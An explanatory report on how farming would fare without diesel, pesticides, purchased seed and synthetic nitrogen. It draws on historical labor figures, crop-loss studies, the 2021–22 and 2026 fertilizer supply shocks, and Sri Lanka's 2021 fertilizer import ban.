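American farmers working with horses around 1900 spent about 94 hours per hectare of maize and 37 per hectare of wheat, according to US Department of Agriculture estimates. At those rates, a 100-hectare maize farm that one family now runs would need 14 to 20 animals and about six people, each working 1,500 hours a season.

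Today's maize crop is much heavier than those once picked by hand, so picking it would take more labor. Before machines, a skilled worker with a wagon and team could pick about 2.5 tonnes of ear maize, measured as grain, in a day. At that rate, one hectare of a modern crop yielding 11 tonnes would take more than four days, so picking 100 hectares in two months would take seven skilled pickers, or perhaps 15 beginners. Iowa grows about 5.3 million hectares of maize. Picking all of it by hand in two months would take nearly 400,000 skilled pickers or 800,000 beginners, in a state of 3.2 million people. Pickers could save part of the crop if they had food, shelter and a way to reach the fields.

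Animals also haul grain slowly. If a two-horse wagon carries 1.5 tonnes about 30 km in a day, 23 wagons would need almost two days to move one 34.5-tonne truckload 50 km. The horses would eat some of the harvest too. Around 1915, American horses and mules ate the crops from about a quarter of the country's harvested land. Straw and rough pasture can supply part of an ox's diet, but an animal plowing all day needs richer feed.

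### Iowa, Cuba and Ethiopia

Iowa has about 9.7 million hectares of maize and soybean, which would need 1.3 to 1.9 million draft animals. The state has roughly 3.5 million cattle, but only about a million are grown cows, and most of the rest are young beef animals. Handlers could train some of the larger steers within months. Horses would take longer. A horse conceived when the diesel ran out would start plowing about four years later, after 11 months of gestation and about three years of growth. If hungry people slaughtered the cattle in the first winter, the wait for oxen would be similar.

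Equipment and skill would also be scarce. An ill-fitting yoke or collar injures the animal, and two oxen can't pull a plow built for a 200-horsepower tractor. Carpenters and blacksmiths could make simple tools, but few know the designs. Iowa's Amish farmers still work with horses and could teach others, but there are far too few of them to train the whole state in one season.

Cuba had a head start in farming without diesel. Farmers there had kept working oxen and had already put more of them to work during an earlier fuel shortage, as Gulf Today's *Oxen and horses put back to work in Cuba* (2019) described. Even so, the town that Coto visited in 2026 had only 18 oxen for 65 farmers. On a farm west of Havana, a pair of oxen pulled the plow while a tractor sat idle, but the owner described his farm as in decline, according to The Star's *Between bullocks and the blockade* (2026).

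Most farmers in Ethiopia still plow with pairs of oxen instead of tractors. Local craftsmen can repair their light wooden plows, and children learn the work from their parents. A loss of diesel would stop the combines on the more mechanized wheat farms and the trucks that bring fertilizer and supply the towns, but farmers would still plant most fields. Many households own one ox or none and have to borrow from neighbors, so Ethiopia could not send trained animals to other countries without reducing its own harvest.

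### Biodiesel, wood gas and electric tractors

Farmers can grow their own fuel on a small share of their land. Boyd and colleagues assume that a hectare of canola yields 3,100 kg of seed, of which 40% becomes oil. Given the oil's density and lower energy content, this replaces about 1,230 liters of diesel. Growing the canola uses 62 liters, and the rest is enough to farm about 27 hectares of wheat. New Zealand could therefore fuel its farms to grow enough wheat to feed its whole population with about 4,600 hectares of canola, or 1% of its grain land. In a severe nuclear winter, it would need up to 7%.

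Processing is a much bigger obstacle than land. Turning the oil into biodiesel requires methanol, which factories make mostly from natural gas or coal, and many engines cannot safely run on a high share of biodiesel. Renewable diesel is more like ordinary diesel, but making it requires hydrogen. Boyd and colleagues assume that electricity, fertilizer and a suitable refinery are available. If a lack of fertilizer halved the canola yield, each hectare of canola would provide enough fuel for only about 13 hectares of wheat. Boyd and colleagues recommend building refineries before a catastrophe because it might be difficult afterward.

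Tractors can also run on wood gas, which needs less industry to produce. A sealed stove heats wood with too little air to burn it fully, producing a mixture of carbon monoxide, hydrogen and nitrogen that an engine can burn. European drivers ran hundreds of thousands of vehicles this way during the Second World War. About 3 kg of dry wood replaces a liter of diesel, so a hectare of maize would take roughly 160 kg of wood. A welder can build the stove from sheet steel, but the engine loses power, tar clogs the filters and leaking carbon monoxide can kill the driver. Wood gas also does not ignite reliably in a diesel engine, so the engine needs either spark plugs or a little diesel injected continuously. Nobody has worked out how quickly workshops could convert millions of tractors, and Moersdorf and colleagues leave the question to future research.

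Electric tractors could run without fuel deliveries, but few exist, and Boyd and colleagues expect farm machinery to be much slower and costlier to electrify than trucks. Large machines need very large batteries. A combine does about 39 kWh of useful work on a hectare of maize, so harvesting 30 hectares in a day would take about 1,170 kWh, as much as the batteries of 17 electric cars hold. Without a grid, recharging the combine every day would take nearly 50 of the 5 kW solar arrays that power Indian irrigation pumps. Smaller jobs are more practical. One of these arrays could supply enough energy for a light electric tractor to plant about 1.5 hectares a day.

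## How much of the harvest do pesticides and purchased seed protect?

Weeds, insects and disease already destroy more than a quarter of the world's main food crops. Without pest control of any kind, they would destroy about half of the wheat and three-quarters of the rice and potatoes. Losing pesticides alone would do less damage at first, because farmers could still hoe weeds and grow resistant varieties. But large grain farms rely on herbicides for most of their weed control and have far too few workers to weed by hand. Farmers who sow grain saved from a modern maize hybrid instead of buying new seed also harvest about a third less.

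### Potential and actual loss

Crop scientists count weeds and plant diseases as pests, along with insects and other animals. The potential loss is the share of a pest-free yield that pests would take with no control at all, and the actual loss is the share they take despite present control. Suppose a wheat field could yield 10 tonnes without pests, the potential loss is 50% and the actual loss is 28%. The farmer now harvests 7.2 tonnes and would harvest 5 tonnes without control, so the harvest would fall by 31%:

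fall from today's harvest = (potential loss − actual loss) ÷ (100% − actual loss)

The most widely used global estimates are for 2001 to 2003 and come from Oerke (2005), in *Crop losses to pests*. The last column applies the formula to them:

| Crop | Potential loss | Actual loss | Fall from today's harvest without control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 50% | 28% | 31% |
| Soybean | 60% | 26% | 46% |
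| Maize | 69% | 31% | 55% |
| Potato | 75% | 40% | 58% |
| Rice | 77% | 37% | 63% |

These potential losses would occur if farmers stopped weeding as well as spraying, so they overstate the loss from stopping pesticides alone. Nobody has a good global figure for how much pesticides alone protect. Across all the crops, weeds account for 34 percentage points of the potential loss, or half the total, and people can remove them with a hoe or a cultivator. Animal pests account for 18 points and disease for 16. Oerke found that controlling insects and disease relies much more heavily on synthetic chemicals than controlling weeds does.

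Oerke's figures are more than 20 years old, and many of the underlying trials took place on research stations, where pests may be worse than on ordinary farms. In a later survey, conducted in the winter of 2016–17, 219 crop health experts in 67 countries estimated the losses that insects, disease and other pests, excluding weeds, cause despite present control. *Expected effects of a global transformation of agricultural pest management* (Möhring, Ba and colleagues, 2025) gives the resulting range as 17 to 30%. The losses were about 17% for potatoes, 21% for soybean, 22% for wheat, 23% for maize and 30% for rice. Oerke's figures excluding weeds are within three percentage points of these for every crop except potatoes, for which his figure is 32%. The experts chose among broad bands such as "5–20%", so the agreement is reassuring but not precise.

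Rice and maize on the plains of northern India and its neighbors lost about 41%, much more than the world average. Farmers in such places lose more now, but some use less pesticide and so would give up less protection if they had to do without it.

### Field trials in China and North America

The best recent measurements come from China. *Evaluation of pest control contributions to the production of three major grain crops* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports trials from 2024 at 149 locations in 15 provinces. The trials compared plots under strict pest control, plots under the farmers' usual control, plots with no control of insects and disease, and plots with no control of insects, disease or weeds. The farmers' usual control saved 28% of the yield of wheat, 36% of rice and 29% of maize. Weeds alone took about 8% of the wheat, 14% of the rice and 15% of the maize. If people could pull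 every weed by hand, the loss without other pest control would therefore fall to roughly 20% for wheat and rice and 14% for maize.

For rice and maize, these losses are far below those in the table. One reason may be that the unprotected plots covered only a fifteenth of a hectare each. Farmers were presumably still spraying the surrounding land, so fewer insects and spores would have blown in than if everyone had stopped. Earlier years of weed control on the land may also have kept losses down. The rice average would have been higher if Liu and colleagues had included Anhui province, where control saved 66% of the crop. They left it out because two neighboring provinces were already included.

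Estimates for North America are higher. The Weed Science Society of America's *Weed impacts on crop yields* lists potential losses to weeds alone of 50% for maize, 52% for soybean and 44% for potato. The maize and soybean research used data from 2007 to 2013, according to Kansas State University's *Uncontrolled weeds would lead to billions in lost crop revenue*. Losses to weeds in Heilongjiang, in northeastern China, were closer to these estimates, at a third of both rice and maize, but maize in Henan, farther south, lost only 7%.

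It is tempting to add up the worst figures for each kind of pest. *Agricultural chemical use and the rural-urban divide in Canada* does this for maize and arrives at a total loss of 73 to 100%, though it calls a season with every maximum at once highly unlikely. Adding also counts some plants twice, since insects cannot eat grain that weeds have already prevented from forming. If weeds take 50%, insects 15% of what remains and disease 8% of the rest, the loss is:

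1 − (0.50 × 0.85 × 0.92) ≈ 61%

Even with the highest figures for all three, the same method leaves about a fifth of the crop.

### Herbicides and no-till farming

Herbicides replaced plowing, cultivating between the rows and hoeing. If farmers lose herbicides, the effects show within weeks, and the weeds that come up with the crop do the most harm. Hoeing a hectare of maize takes very roughly 200 hours, so a 100-hectare farm that one family now runs would need 20,000 hours of work. Finishing in six weeks would take about 67 people working 50 hours a week.

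No-till farms would have the most trouble without herbicide, because they rely on it instead of the plow to control weeds. Their owners could go back to plowing, but that takes much more diesel, and many no longer own a plow. If diesel and herbicides ran out together, they could neither plow nor spray.

Weeds also get worse from year to year. A large pigweed plant can shed more than 100,000 seeds, many of which survive in the soil for years. If only one in 10,000 grew to maturity, that plant would leave ten the following summer. One-season trials on clean land therefore probably understate the loss in the second and third years. Some farmers are already losing part of the protection herbicides give, because resistant weeds are spreading rapidly, according to *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications*.

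### Fungicides and potato blight

How much a farmer loses without fungicide depends mostly on the weather. In a dry year a wheat crop might hardly suffer, while in a wet one rust and other leaf diseases can spread through a whole region. Fusarium, a fungus that attacks the ears, also leaves toxins in the grain, so some of the harvest may be unsafe to eat.

Potato blight is the extreme case. It spreads by spores in cool, wet weather. If the infected leaf area grows tenfold each week, a field that is 0.1% infected is dead three weeks later. Irish farmers had no fungicide when blight arrived in 1845, and they lost at least a third of the crop that year and most of it in 1846. About a million people died in the famine that followed. Farmers in the wetter parts of Europe now spray about once a week for much of the season, and the experts surveyed in 2016–17 estimated the remaining loss to blight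 in northwestern Europe at 3%.

Potato blight survives the winter in infected tubers, so farmers who left diseased potatoes in the ground or kept them for planting would start the next season with more blight. Resistant varieties help, but the organism has repeatedly evolved to overcome them. Older copper sprays also work, and a small workshop could mix them if it had copper sulfate and lime.

Rotation and resistant varieties protect cereals better than they protect potatoes. A shortage of nitrogen would reduce some diseases, because fungi do well in dense, well-fertilized crops. But a thin crop casts less shade, so weeds do better. Because of these effects, multiplying the loss from missing fertilizer by the loss from missing pesticides gives only a rough estimate of their combined effect.

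### Insecticides

Damage from insects is patchier, and spraying sometimes causes it. In Southeast Asia, heavy insecticide use killed the spiders and other predators that eat the brown planthopper, a small insect that sucks sap from rice, and outbreaks followed. Indonesia banned 57 insecticides on rice in 1986, and its harvests kept growing. Losing insecticides might therefore do little harm on some fields once the predators had recovered.

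Other insects would be harder to control without insecticides. The fall armyworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat maize and other cereals, can fly up to 500 km in a night, so a farmer cannot avoid it by keeping one field clean. Crop rotation works well against the corn rootworm, whose larvae survive on little except maize roots. Many farmers also plant maize with an added gene that makes it poisonous to certain caterpillars. This protection needs no spray, but farmers must buy the seed. Insecticides also protect stored grain, so part of the loss without them would come after the harvest.

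### Why farmers can keep wheat seed but not hybrid maize

Wheat, rice and soybean flowers mostly pollinate themselves, so the seed grows into plants nearly identical to the parent. A farmer can save it for years, as long as it stays dry, clean and free of disease. The main exception is hybrid rice, which covers roughly half of China's rice land. Wheat takes about 150 kg of seed per hectare, or 2% of an 8-tonne harvest.

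Maize is different because most of it is hybrid. Breeders pollinate maize plants with their own pollen for several generations to produce uniform but weak lines, then cross two of these lines. The offspring carry two different versions of many genes, with the stronger version often masking a weak one, and they yield far more than either parent. When the hybrids pollinate one another, half of those gene pairs on average end up with two copies of the same version, and the weak ones show. The expected result is simple:

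yield from saved seed = hybrid yield − ½ × (hybrid yield − average parent yield)

Aguilar, Lamkey and Edwards (2026), in *Dual genetic mechanisms of heterosis*, tested this at five sites in Iowa in 2007 and 2008. One hybrid yielded 10.6 tonnes per hectare and its parents averaged 3.5, so the formula predicts a loss of about 3.6 tonnes. The measured loss was 3.8. Across six such hybrids, known as single crosses, saved seed yielded 2.2 to 4.1 tonnes less, an average loss of about a third. Crosses between genetically mixed populations lost only 1.2 to 2.2 tonnes, or 14 to 24%. In theory, the third generation should yield about as much as the second if the plants keep pollinating one another at random.

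American farmers are heavily exposed to a loss of purchased seed, since single crosses made up more than 85% of US maize production by 1990, according to *Breeding Diploid F1 Hybrid Potatoes for Propagation from Botanical Seed (TPS)*. *Ms44-SPT* notes that most hybrids sold in sub-Saharan Africa are three-way crosses, which generally lose less yield than single crosses when resown. Many African farmers already resow hybrids when they cannot afford new seed. *Validating a novel genetic technology for hybrid maize seed production* cites surveys in which 13% of farmers in Zambia grew recycled maize seed and, over seven years, 22 to 38% did so in Malawi.

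The drop would probably come a year late, because seed companies grow their crop the summer before farmers plant it. If industry stopped in winter, most of the seed for spring would already exist. To make more, seed growers plant the two parent lines side by side and remove the tassels, which shed the pollen, from every plant of one line before it can pollinate itself. The work is slow, but crews in Africa do it by hand, so it is possible without much machinery. It does require the parent lines, which ordinary farmers do not have.

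### Could farmers manage with much less pesticide?

Many critics argue that farms overuse pesticides and could use less with little loss of yield. Some good evidence supports them, including Indonesia's experience with rice and Oerke's own finding that crop losses had not clearly fallen in 40 years even though pesticide use had risen. His explanation is that pesticides let farmers grow denser, higher-yielding and more vulnerable crops without losing a larger share of them. If he is right, the flat trend does not show that the chemicals were useless. In the Chinese wheat trials, strict control under a technician's supervision saved 35% of the yield and farmers' usual methods saved 23%, which suggests that farmers could save much more by improving their timing and choice of treatment.

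Möhring and colleagues asked 517 experts what would happen if the world used little or no pesticide and adopted other methods of pest control. On average, the experts expected the quantity of food to improve slightly and water, soil and wildlife to benefit much more. They were least optimistic about costs, farmers' short-term income and the ability to withstand extreme pest outbreaks, and they expected more drawbacks in the intensive farming of Europe and North America than in poor regions. These are opinions on a scale from −10 to +10, not measured yields, and nearly a third of the respondents worked on Europe. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a well-planned reduction would cause a food crisis.

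A sudden, total halt to pesticide use differs from a planned reduction. A farmer who plans to halve his use can drop the least useful sprays first, take years to change varieties and rotations, and buy a mechanical weeder. Most importantly, he can still spray if blight appears. After a halt, he and all his neighbors would lose even the most valuable treatments. The usual substitutes also need diesel or labor, and both might be scarce.

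Stored pesticides could reduce crop losses in the first season. The world used 3.7 million tonnes of pesticides in 2023, about a thirtieth of the weight of its nitrogen fertilizer, so they are much easier to stockpile and move. Many keep for two years or more. If farmers saved them for potatoes, the weediest fields and outbreaks, one year's normal supply might last several years.

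## How concentrated is ammonia production, and what have supply shocks shown?

Farmers use too much nitrogen fertilizer to stockpile it easily, so they depend on continuous ammonia production and shipping. China makes almost a third of the world's ammonia, and the countries around the Persian Gulf sell up to 40% of internationally traded urea. Fertilizer prices more than tripled in 2021–2022, and urea prices nearly doubled after the Strait of Hormuz closed in 2026. World cereal harvests hardly fell either time, but both shocks removed only a small part of the world's nitrogen fertilizer, so they are weak evidence of how a total halt in supply would affect harvests.

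### Where ammonia comes from

The US Geological Survey measures ammonia by the nitrogen it contains. Its estimates for 2025, from USGS (2026), are:

| Producer | Nitrogen in ammonia (million tonnes) | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| China | 49 | 31% |
| India | 15 | 9% |
| Russia | 15 | 9% |
| United States | 14 | 9% |
| Saudi Arabia, Iran and Qatar | 13 | 8% |
| All others | 54 | 34% |

Coal supplies an estimated 70 to 80% of China's ammonia production, according to the International Food Policy Research Institute's *The Iran war’s impacts on global fertilizer markets and food production*. This coal-based output is 21 to 25% of the world's ammonia, and a gas shortage would not directly affect it. Most other countries use natural gas, and some have to import it, including India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. These three receive liquefied gas by ship from the Gulf, so a blocked sea route can halt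 production at plants far from any fighting.

Large producers often use most of their nitrogen at home. India shares second place in ammonia production, yet it imports more urea than any other country, 8 to 10 million tonnes a year. *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks*, by Arita, Wang and Glauber, puts this at almost a fifth of world urea imports. World trade in urea is therefore about 50 million tonnes a year. Urea is 46% nitrogen, so this trade contains about 23 million tonnes of nitrogen, or 14% of the nitrogen in the world's ammonia.

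Estimates of the Gulf's share of urea exports vary. Arita and colleagues put it at roughly 40% and IFPRI at 36%, while the World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies* puts the whole Middle East's share at nearly a quarter. Part of the difference probably comes from Iran. Official statistics show almost no Iranian exports because of sanctions, but the fertilizer industry's association believes Iran is the Gulf's largest urea exporter.

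By the highest estimate, the Gulf can export about 21 million tonnes of urea a year. This contains 9.7 million tonnes of nitrogen, about 9% of the 107 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen that farmers used in 2019. Losing these exports would affect some countries much more than others. Australia bought over 60% of its urea from the Middle East in 2025, and Brazil, which imports nearly all its urea, typically gets about half from there, according to the price-reporting agency Argus.

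### Stocks, restarts and new plants

Good figures for the world's fertilizer stocks are hard to find, but many countries seem to hold a season's supply or less. When the Iran war began at the end of February 2026, Australia had enough to last until mid-April. India had enough for the crops it sows when the monsoon arrives in June, but it was unclear whether it had enough for the winter wheat that follows. Urea keeps for several months, though heat and damp spoil it.

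A plant loses only hours or days of output in a brief stoppage, but restarting after a full shutdown usually takes five to eight weeks, long enough for farmers to miss the period when a crop needs nitrogen. Repairs to a badly damaged plant can take several years, according to IFPRI's *Iran war*. Building a new ammonia plant takes three to five years.

Arita and colleagues think the remaining plants could not make up for lost ones, because plants already run at 85 to 95% of capacity when prices are high. Antip (2025), in *Fertilizer market developments*, found a little more slack before the war, since companies had been adding capacity faster than demand grew. The industry expected nitrogen capacity in 2026 to be 4% higher than in 2024. That increase would replace less than half of what the Gulf makes, and some plants are idle because their gas costs too much.

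### The gas shock of 2021 and 2022

European gas cost about €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021. Demand then recovered from the pandemic, Russian deliveries fell short, and by October the price had passed €100. An efficient plant uses about 10 megawatt-hours of gas to make a tonne of ammonia, so the cost of gas per tonne rose from about €200 to more than €1,000. The Norwegian company Yara had already cut about 40% of its European ammonia production in September.

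Governments then restricted fertilizer exports to keep domestic prices low, which reduced supply abroad. China began using customs inspections to hold back exports in late 2021, and Russia set export quotas that December. Chinese urea exports fell from 5–6 million tonnes in 2021 to 0.26 million in 2024. Egypt and Indonesia also restricted sales, and Arita and colleagues calculate that the four countries had supplied about 35% of world fertilizer exports.

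Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Western sanctions on Russia and Belarus disrupted trade even though they exempted agricultural products, according to the Food Security Portal's *Input Markets*. The war also shut the pipeline that carried Russian ammonia across Ukraine. In August, European gas briefly passed €300 per megawatt-hour. At that price, the gas needed to make one tonne of ammonia cost €3,000, far more than the ammonia would sell for. By the industry's count, producers had by then cut about 70% of Europe's ammonia capacity. The World Bank's fertilizer price index rose by more than 100% in 2021 and another 55% in 2022, to over three times its 2020 level.

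European production stayed low after the worst had passed. Comparing USGS (2022) with USGS (2025) gives these changes in the nitrogen content of ammonia output:

| Country | 2020 (million tonnes) | 2023 (million tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.33 | 1.72 | −26% |
| Poland | 2.26 | 1.56 | −31% |
| Russia | 16.1 | 14.0 | −13% |
| India | 12.2 | 15.3 | +25% |
| China | 39.0 | 47.0 | +21% |

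The German loss may be overstated, because USGS later raised its 2024 figure for Germany from 1.7 to 2.2 million tonnes, and its 2023 figure may also be too low. Some of China's increase may come from better statistics. Still, production fell by about 3.4 million tonnes in Germany, Poland and Russia combined, and rose by nearly as much in India alone.

### Fertilizer use and harvests after 2022

World nitrogen use fell by only a few percent in 2022. Farmers cut phosphorus and potassium more, which made sense because soils hold these nutrients for years. The largest cuts were in regions with the poorest farmers. Fertilizer use in Africa fell by 25%, according to a declaration by African governments that IFPRI cites.

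Average crop yields worldwide did not fall. Africa's loss was too small to show up in the world average because farmers there use only about 18 kg of fertilizer per hectare, so a cut of a quarter is 4.5 kg. If each kilogram adds 15 kg of grain, the cut would have reduced grain output by about 70 kg per hectare, perhaps 4% of a typical African harvest. That is a serious loss for a family that eats what it grows.

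High crop prices also helped. The war disrupted Ukrainian exports and made grain expensive in 2022, so farmers with money or credit could still profit from using costly fertilizer. Nitrogen left in the soil would also have delayed some of the damage, and fertilizer prices had fallen well below their peak by the time it might have appeared.

### The Hormuz closure of 2026

The Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, closed to most shipping after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. The closure put about a third of the world's seaborne fertilizer trade at risk. It cut off Gulf exports of urea, gas needed by fertilizer plants in South Asia, and diammonium phosphate (DAP, a common phosphorus fertilizer), of which the Gulf can export about 4 million tonnes a year. Iran halted ammonia production, Qatar suspended urea and ammonia production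 after its plants were damaged, and India cut fertilizer output for lack of gas.

China's ban on urea and phosphate exports, which it planned to continue through August, made the shortage worse at first. The ban kept 5 to 7 million tonnes of urea off the world market, according to RANE's *Assessing the Iran War's Impact on Global Fertilizer Supplies* (2026). World fertilizer trade in the first four months of the year was 20 to 25% lower than a year earlier, according to FAO figures in Syngenta's *Global Food Supplies Ample, but Risks Growing*.

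By April urea cost over $850 a tonne, 80% more than in February. *Landscape of fertilizer markets* (Leconte-Demarsy, 2026) reported a smaller rise of 53% by mid-April for an average of American, Brazilian and Indian prices. Either way, the shock was milder than in 2021–2022. According to the World Bank, this was because farmers in the Northern Hemisphere had already secured much of their spring fertilizer, gas prices rose less than after the invasion of Ukraine, and traders were moving more goods out of the Gulf by land.

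China lifted its ban at the end of May, as spring demand in the north was ending, and prices began to ease. In India's import tenders, sellers' offers in August were 12% below the price India had paid in June (Business Standard's *India urea offers fall 12% as fertiliser supplies recover from war shock* (2026)). By October they had fallen nearly another 10% (Business Standard's *Urea offers in India tender fall nearly 10%, offering relief to farmers* (2026)), to about a fifth below the June price. China was set to supply most of the August purchase, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China To Supply Bulk Of India’s Fertilizer Tender In Major Sale* (2026). IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure* (2026) reports that nitrogen prices were returning to pre-war levels by September 18.

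The strait stayed shut throughout. In early December about 8 ships a day were crossing with working transponders, 6% of the pre-war 138, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). Others may have crossed with their transponders off. If the fall in exports that Rahman (2026) reports in *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies* applied equally to urea and lasted a full year, it would remove about 6% of the world's nitrogen fertilizer.

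The recovery was faster than economists had expected. The central scenario of a North Dakota State University model (*NDSU Agricultural Trade Monitor*, 2026) had urea prices in New Orleans peaking in July. In the version that Arita and colleagues used, Gulf trade recovered to half its normal level by August, but urea stayed above its pre-war price through the end of the year. That forecast assumed China would keep its tight 2024 export limits. When they instead assumed that China and others would return to their earlier export levels, 6.1 million tonnes of urea came back to the market and the price fell below its pre-war level by early 2027. China's decision on exports seems to have mattered more than the strait.

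Phosphorus fertilizer remained scarce because sulfur was in short supply. Refineries recover sulfur from oil and gas, and factories turn it into the sulfuric acid used to dissolve phosphate rock. The Gulf supplies 40 to 50% of internationally traded sulfur, so the closure also affected phosphate producers in Morocco and China. Sulfur prices doubled between January and May. China could replace the Gulf's urea by exporting more of its own, but nobody had a similar surplus of sulfur.

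### Did the shortage reduce the 2026 harvest?

FAO forecast on December 4 that the world would harvest 3,000 million tonnes of cereals in 2026, 1.7% less than the year before. That would be about 52 million tonnes below the record but still the second-largest harvest ever, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026). Harvests often change by a percent or two in an ordinary year.

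A rough calculation suggests that fertilizer explains less than half of the drop. By mid-June the closure had held back about 3.9 million tonnes of urea, containing 1.8 million tonnes of nitrogen. If all of that nitrogen had been meant for cereals harvested that year, and each kilogram would have added 10 kg of grain, the loss is 18 million tonnes, or 0.6% of the harvest. This estimate is probably too high for the urea itself, since cereals receive only a little over half of the world's nitrogen and many farmers already had their supplies. But it leaves out the urea that Indian plants could not make and any fertilizer that farmers did not use because of the price.

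Differences among crops suggest the same conclusion. In November, FAO forecast wheat and maize production above their five-year averages, although both crops need a lot of nitrogen. It expected rice production to fall for the first time in four seasons, and blamed low profits for growers and bad weather from El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that often brings drought to South and Southeast Asia. Fertilizer is only one of the costs behind the low profits, so its share of the rice loss is unknown.

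More of the effect may come in 2027, because farmers who bought fertilizer between April and June, when it was least affordable relative to crop prices, were mostly preparing for later harvests. FAO's director-general predicted lower yields in late 2026 and into 2027, according to Farming News' *Fertilizer scarcity will affect next harvests and food supplies, FAO warns*. South African farmers may plant about 10% less maize because of high costs and the risk of drought, although prospects in Argentina are good. FAO's chief economist, Maximo Torero, projected that a lasting disruption would leave 522 million people hungry in 2030 instead of 503 million, according to IFDC (2026), a fertilizer research center.

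The damage may be less than the director-general predicted, because nitrogen was much cheaper again by the time northern farmers sowed their winter wheat, and using less phosphorus for one season does little harm on most well-fertilized soils. Forecasters put the chance of a historically strong El Niño in late 2026 at 83%, so if the 2027 harvest is poor, it will be hard to tell how much of the loss came from using less fertilizer.

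### Why farmers barely cut back when prices rise

A farmer who wants the most profit adds nitrogen until the last kilogram only just pays for itself:

extra grain from the last kilogram of nitrogen = price of nitrogen ÷ price of grain

Applying this rule to the long-term curve for English wheat, with wheat at $230 a tonne, gives:

| Price of urea per tonne | Most profitable nitrogen rate (kg/ha) | Long-term yield (t/ha) |
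|---|---|---|
| $470 (February 2026) | 221 | 8.9 |
| $850 (April 2026) | 207 | 8.8 |
| $4,700 | 59 | 4.9 |
| None for sale | 0 | 1.9 |

The 80% price rise in 2026 would have led this farmer to use 6% less nitrogen and lose 1% of the yield. Some fertilizer would be worth buying even at ten times the price. If the price of wheat had also risen by 80%, the farmer would have had no reason to cut back. In 2022, grain prices did rise along with fertilizer prices, but by less.

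Farmers who overuse nitrogen can cut back with almost no loss of grain. But a poor farmer who can afford only 20 kg may have to buy less for lack of money, and loses a lot of grain with each kilogram given up.

Subsidies also shield many of the largest buyers from price changes. India fixes what farmers pay for urea and covers the difference, so their use hardly changes when the world price does. India's subsidy bill for the year may reach 2.5 trillion rupees, 47% over budget, according to Business Standard's *Urea price fall may limit fertiliser subsidy hit in FY27* (2026). Subsidies do not add to the fertilizer supply, so if Indian farmers keep using the same amount during a shortage, farmers in places like Brazil and Southeast Asia have to make most of the cuts.

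Economists summarize these reactions as an elasticity, the percentage change in purchases for each 1% change in price. Under the most severe export limits that Arita and colleagues modeled, exporters withheld 3.5 million tonnes of urea, or 7% of world trade, and the price rose by $134 a tonne. That increase is about 16% of the peak price in the central scenario, so the elasticity of imports is roughly −0.5. The elasticity for the English wheat field in the table is only about −0.1. Importing countries respond more because some can draw on stocks or domestic production, and because many of their farmers have less money.

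### From a small cut to a total halt

Yield losses grow faster than cuts in nitrogen, so the fact that world yields did not fall when prices tripled doesn't show that farming can manage with far less fertilizer. In the wheat field, cutting nitrogen by 6% lowers the yield by 1%. Simple scaling would therefore predict a loss of about 16% if nitrogen ran out, but the curve gives an eventual loss of 79%.

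Market models fail for a similar reason. With an elasticity of −0.5, the price would have to quadruple to halve urea imports and rise a hundredfold to cut them by 90%. Nobody has observed prices near that level, and in the model no price would reduce imports to zero. The model's elasticities come from 25 years of trade in which buyers could always find more supply somewhere.

China could replace lost Gulf supplies in 2026 because its plants run mostly on its own coal and are far from the war. European companies kept making fertilizer in 2022 by importing ammonia from countries with cheap gas. If plants in every country stopped, there would be no one to import from and no new fertilizer for an Indian subsidy to pay for. Using nitrogen would still be worthwhile for farmers when grain prices were high, but only those who already had some stored could do so.

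If ammonia production stopped entirely, export bans would probably be at least as common as in 2021, when China and Russia restricted sales while their own plants were still running. A government holding a few months of urea would have even more reason to keep it, and countries like Australia that store little and import most of their supply might run out within weeks. Farmers in much of Africa would have almost no stock.

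In 2021, Sri Lanka's government banned fertilizer imports, which deprived the country's farmers of most of their fertilizer for a whole growing season. Neither of the other two shocks cut any country's supply that much for that long.

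## What did Sri Lanka's 2021 fertilizer ban do to its harvests?

Sri Lanka's average rice yield fell by 34% in the first main season after the government banned imports of synthetic fertilizer and pesticides in May 2021. The ban probably caused most of that loss, because the crop was nearly ready to harvest before the currency collapsed and fuel ran short. Over the full year, rice output fell by 1.76 million tonnes. It recovered almost two-thirds of that loss the following year, after India and aid donors helped pay for new fertilizer. Millions of people went short of food, but Sri Lanka avoided famine, largely because it could still import rice.

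### From a ten-year plan to an overnight ban

Sri Lankan governments had subsidized fertilizer since 1962. From mid-2020, rice farmers received it free for up to 5 acres (2 hectares), according to PRCI, a research program on food policy. According to *The politics of glyphosate regulation*, the new president, Gotabaya Rajapaksa, told parliament in January 2020 that he wanted all farms to use only organic fertilizer within a decade. Instead, he announced a complete ban on importing synthetic fertilizer on April 22, 2021. The cabinet approved it five days later, and it took effect on May 6.

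The government's main stated reason was health. In and around the north-central region, many people suffer from a chronic kidney disease of unknown cause, and campaigners blamed agrochemicals. Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence in *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* and found that studies with control groups had not confirmed the link. Fertilizer had polluted groundwater with nitrate in some places, but they found nothing that justified banning every product on every crop.

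The government also had a financial motive. Fertilizer imports and subsidies cost about $400 million a year, and the country was running out of foreign currency after the pandemic stopped tourism. Saving foreign exchange was the ban's "actual purpose", according to slides published by the economics site VoxDev (2026).

### Too little compost

The government expected organic fertilizer to replace synthetic fertilizer. It offered farmers 12,500 rupees per hectare to make their own and had soldiers make compost. But in the first main season it distributed only 23 kg of solid organic fertilizer per hectare of rice. At 1.5% nitrogen, that contains about 0.35 kg of nitrogen. A year earlier, farmers had received 175 kg of urea per hectare, which contains 80 kg of nitrogen.

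Farmers would have needed more than 5 tonnes of compost per hectare to match that urea, and compost releases nitrogen too slowly for a crop that ripens in a few months. Drechsel and colleagues cite a survey in which 95% of the farmers who began making compost could not produce the recommended minimum of 5 tonnes per hectare. New companies rushed to sell compost, and some sold mud from reservoirs as compost.

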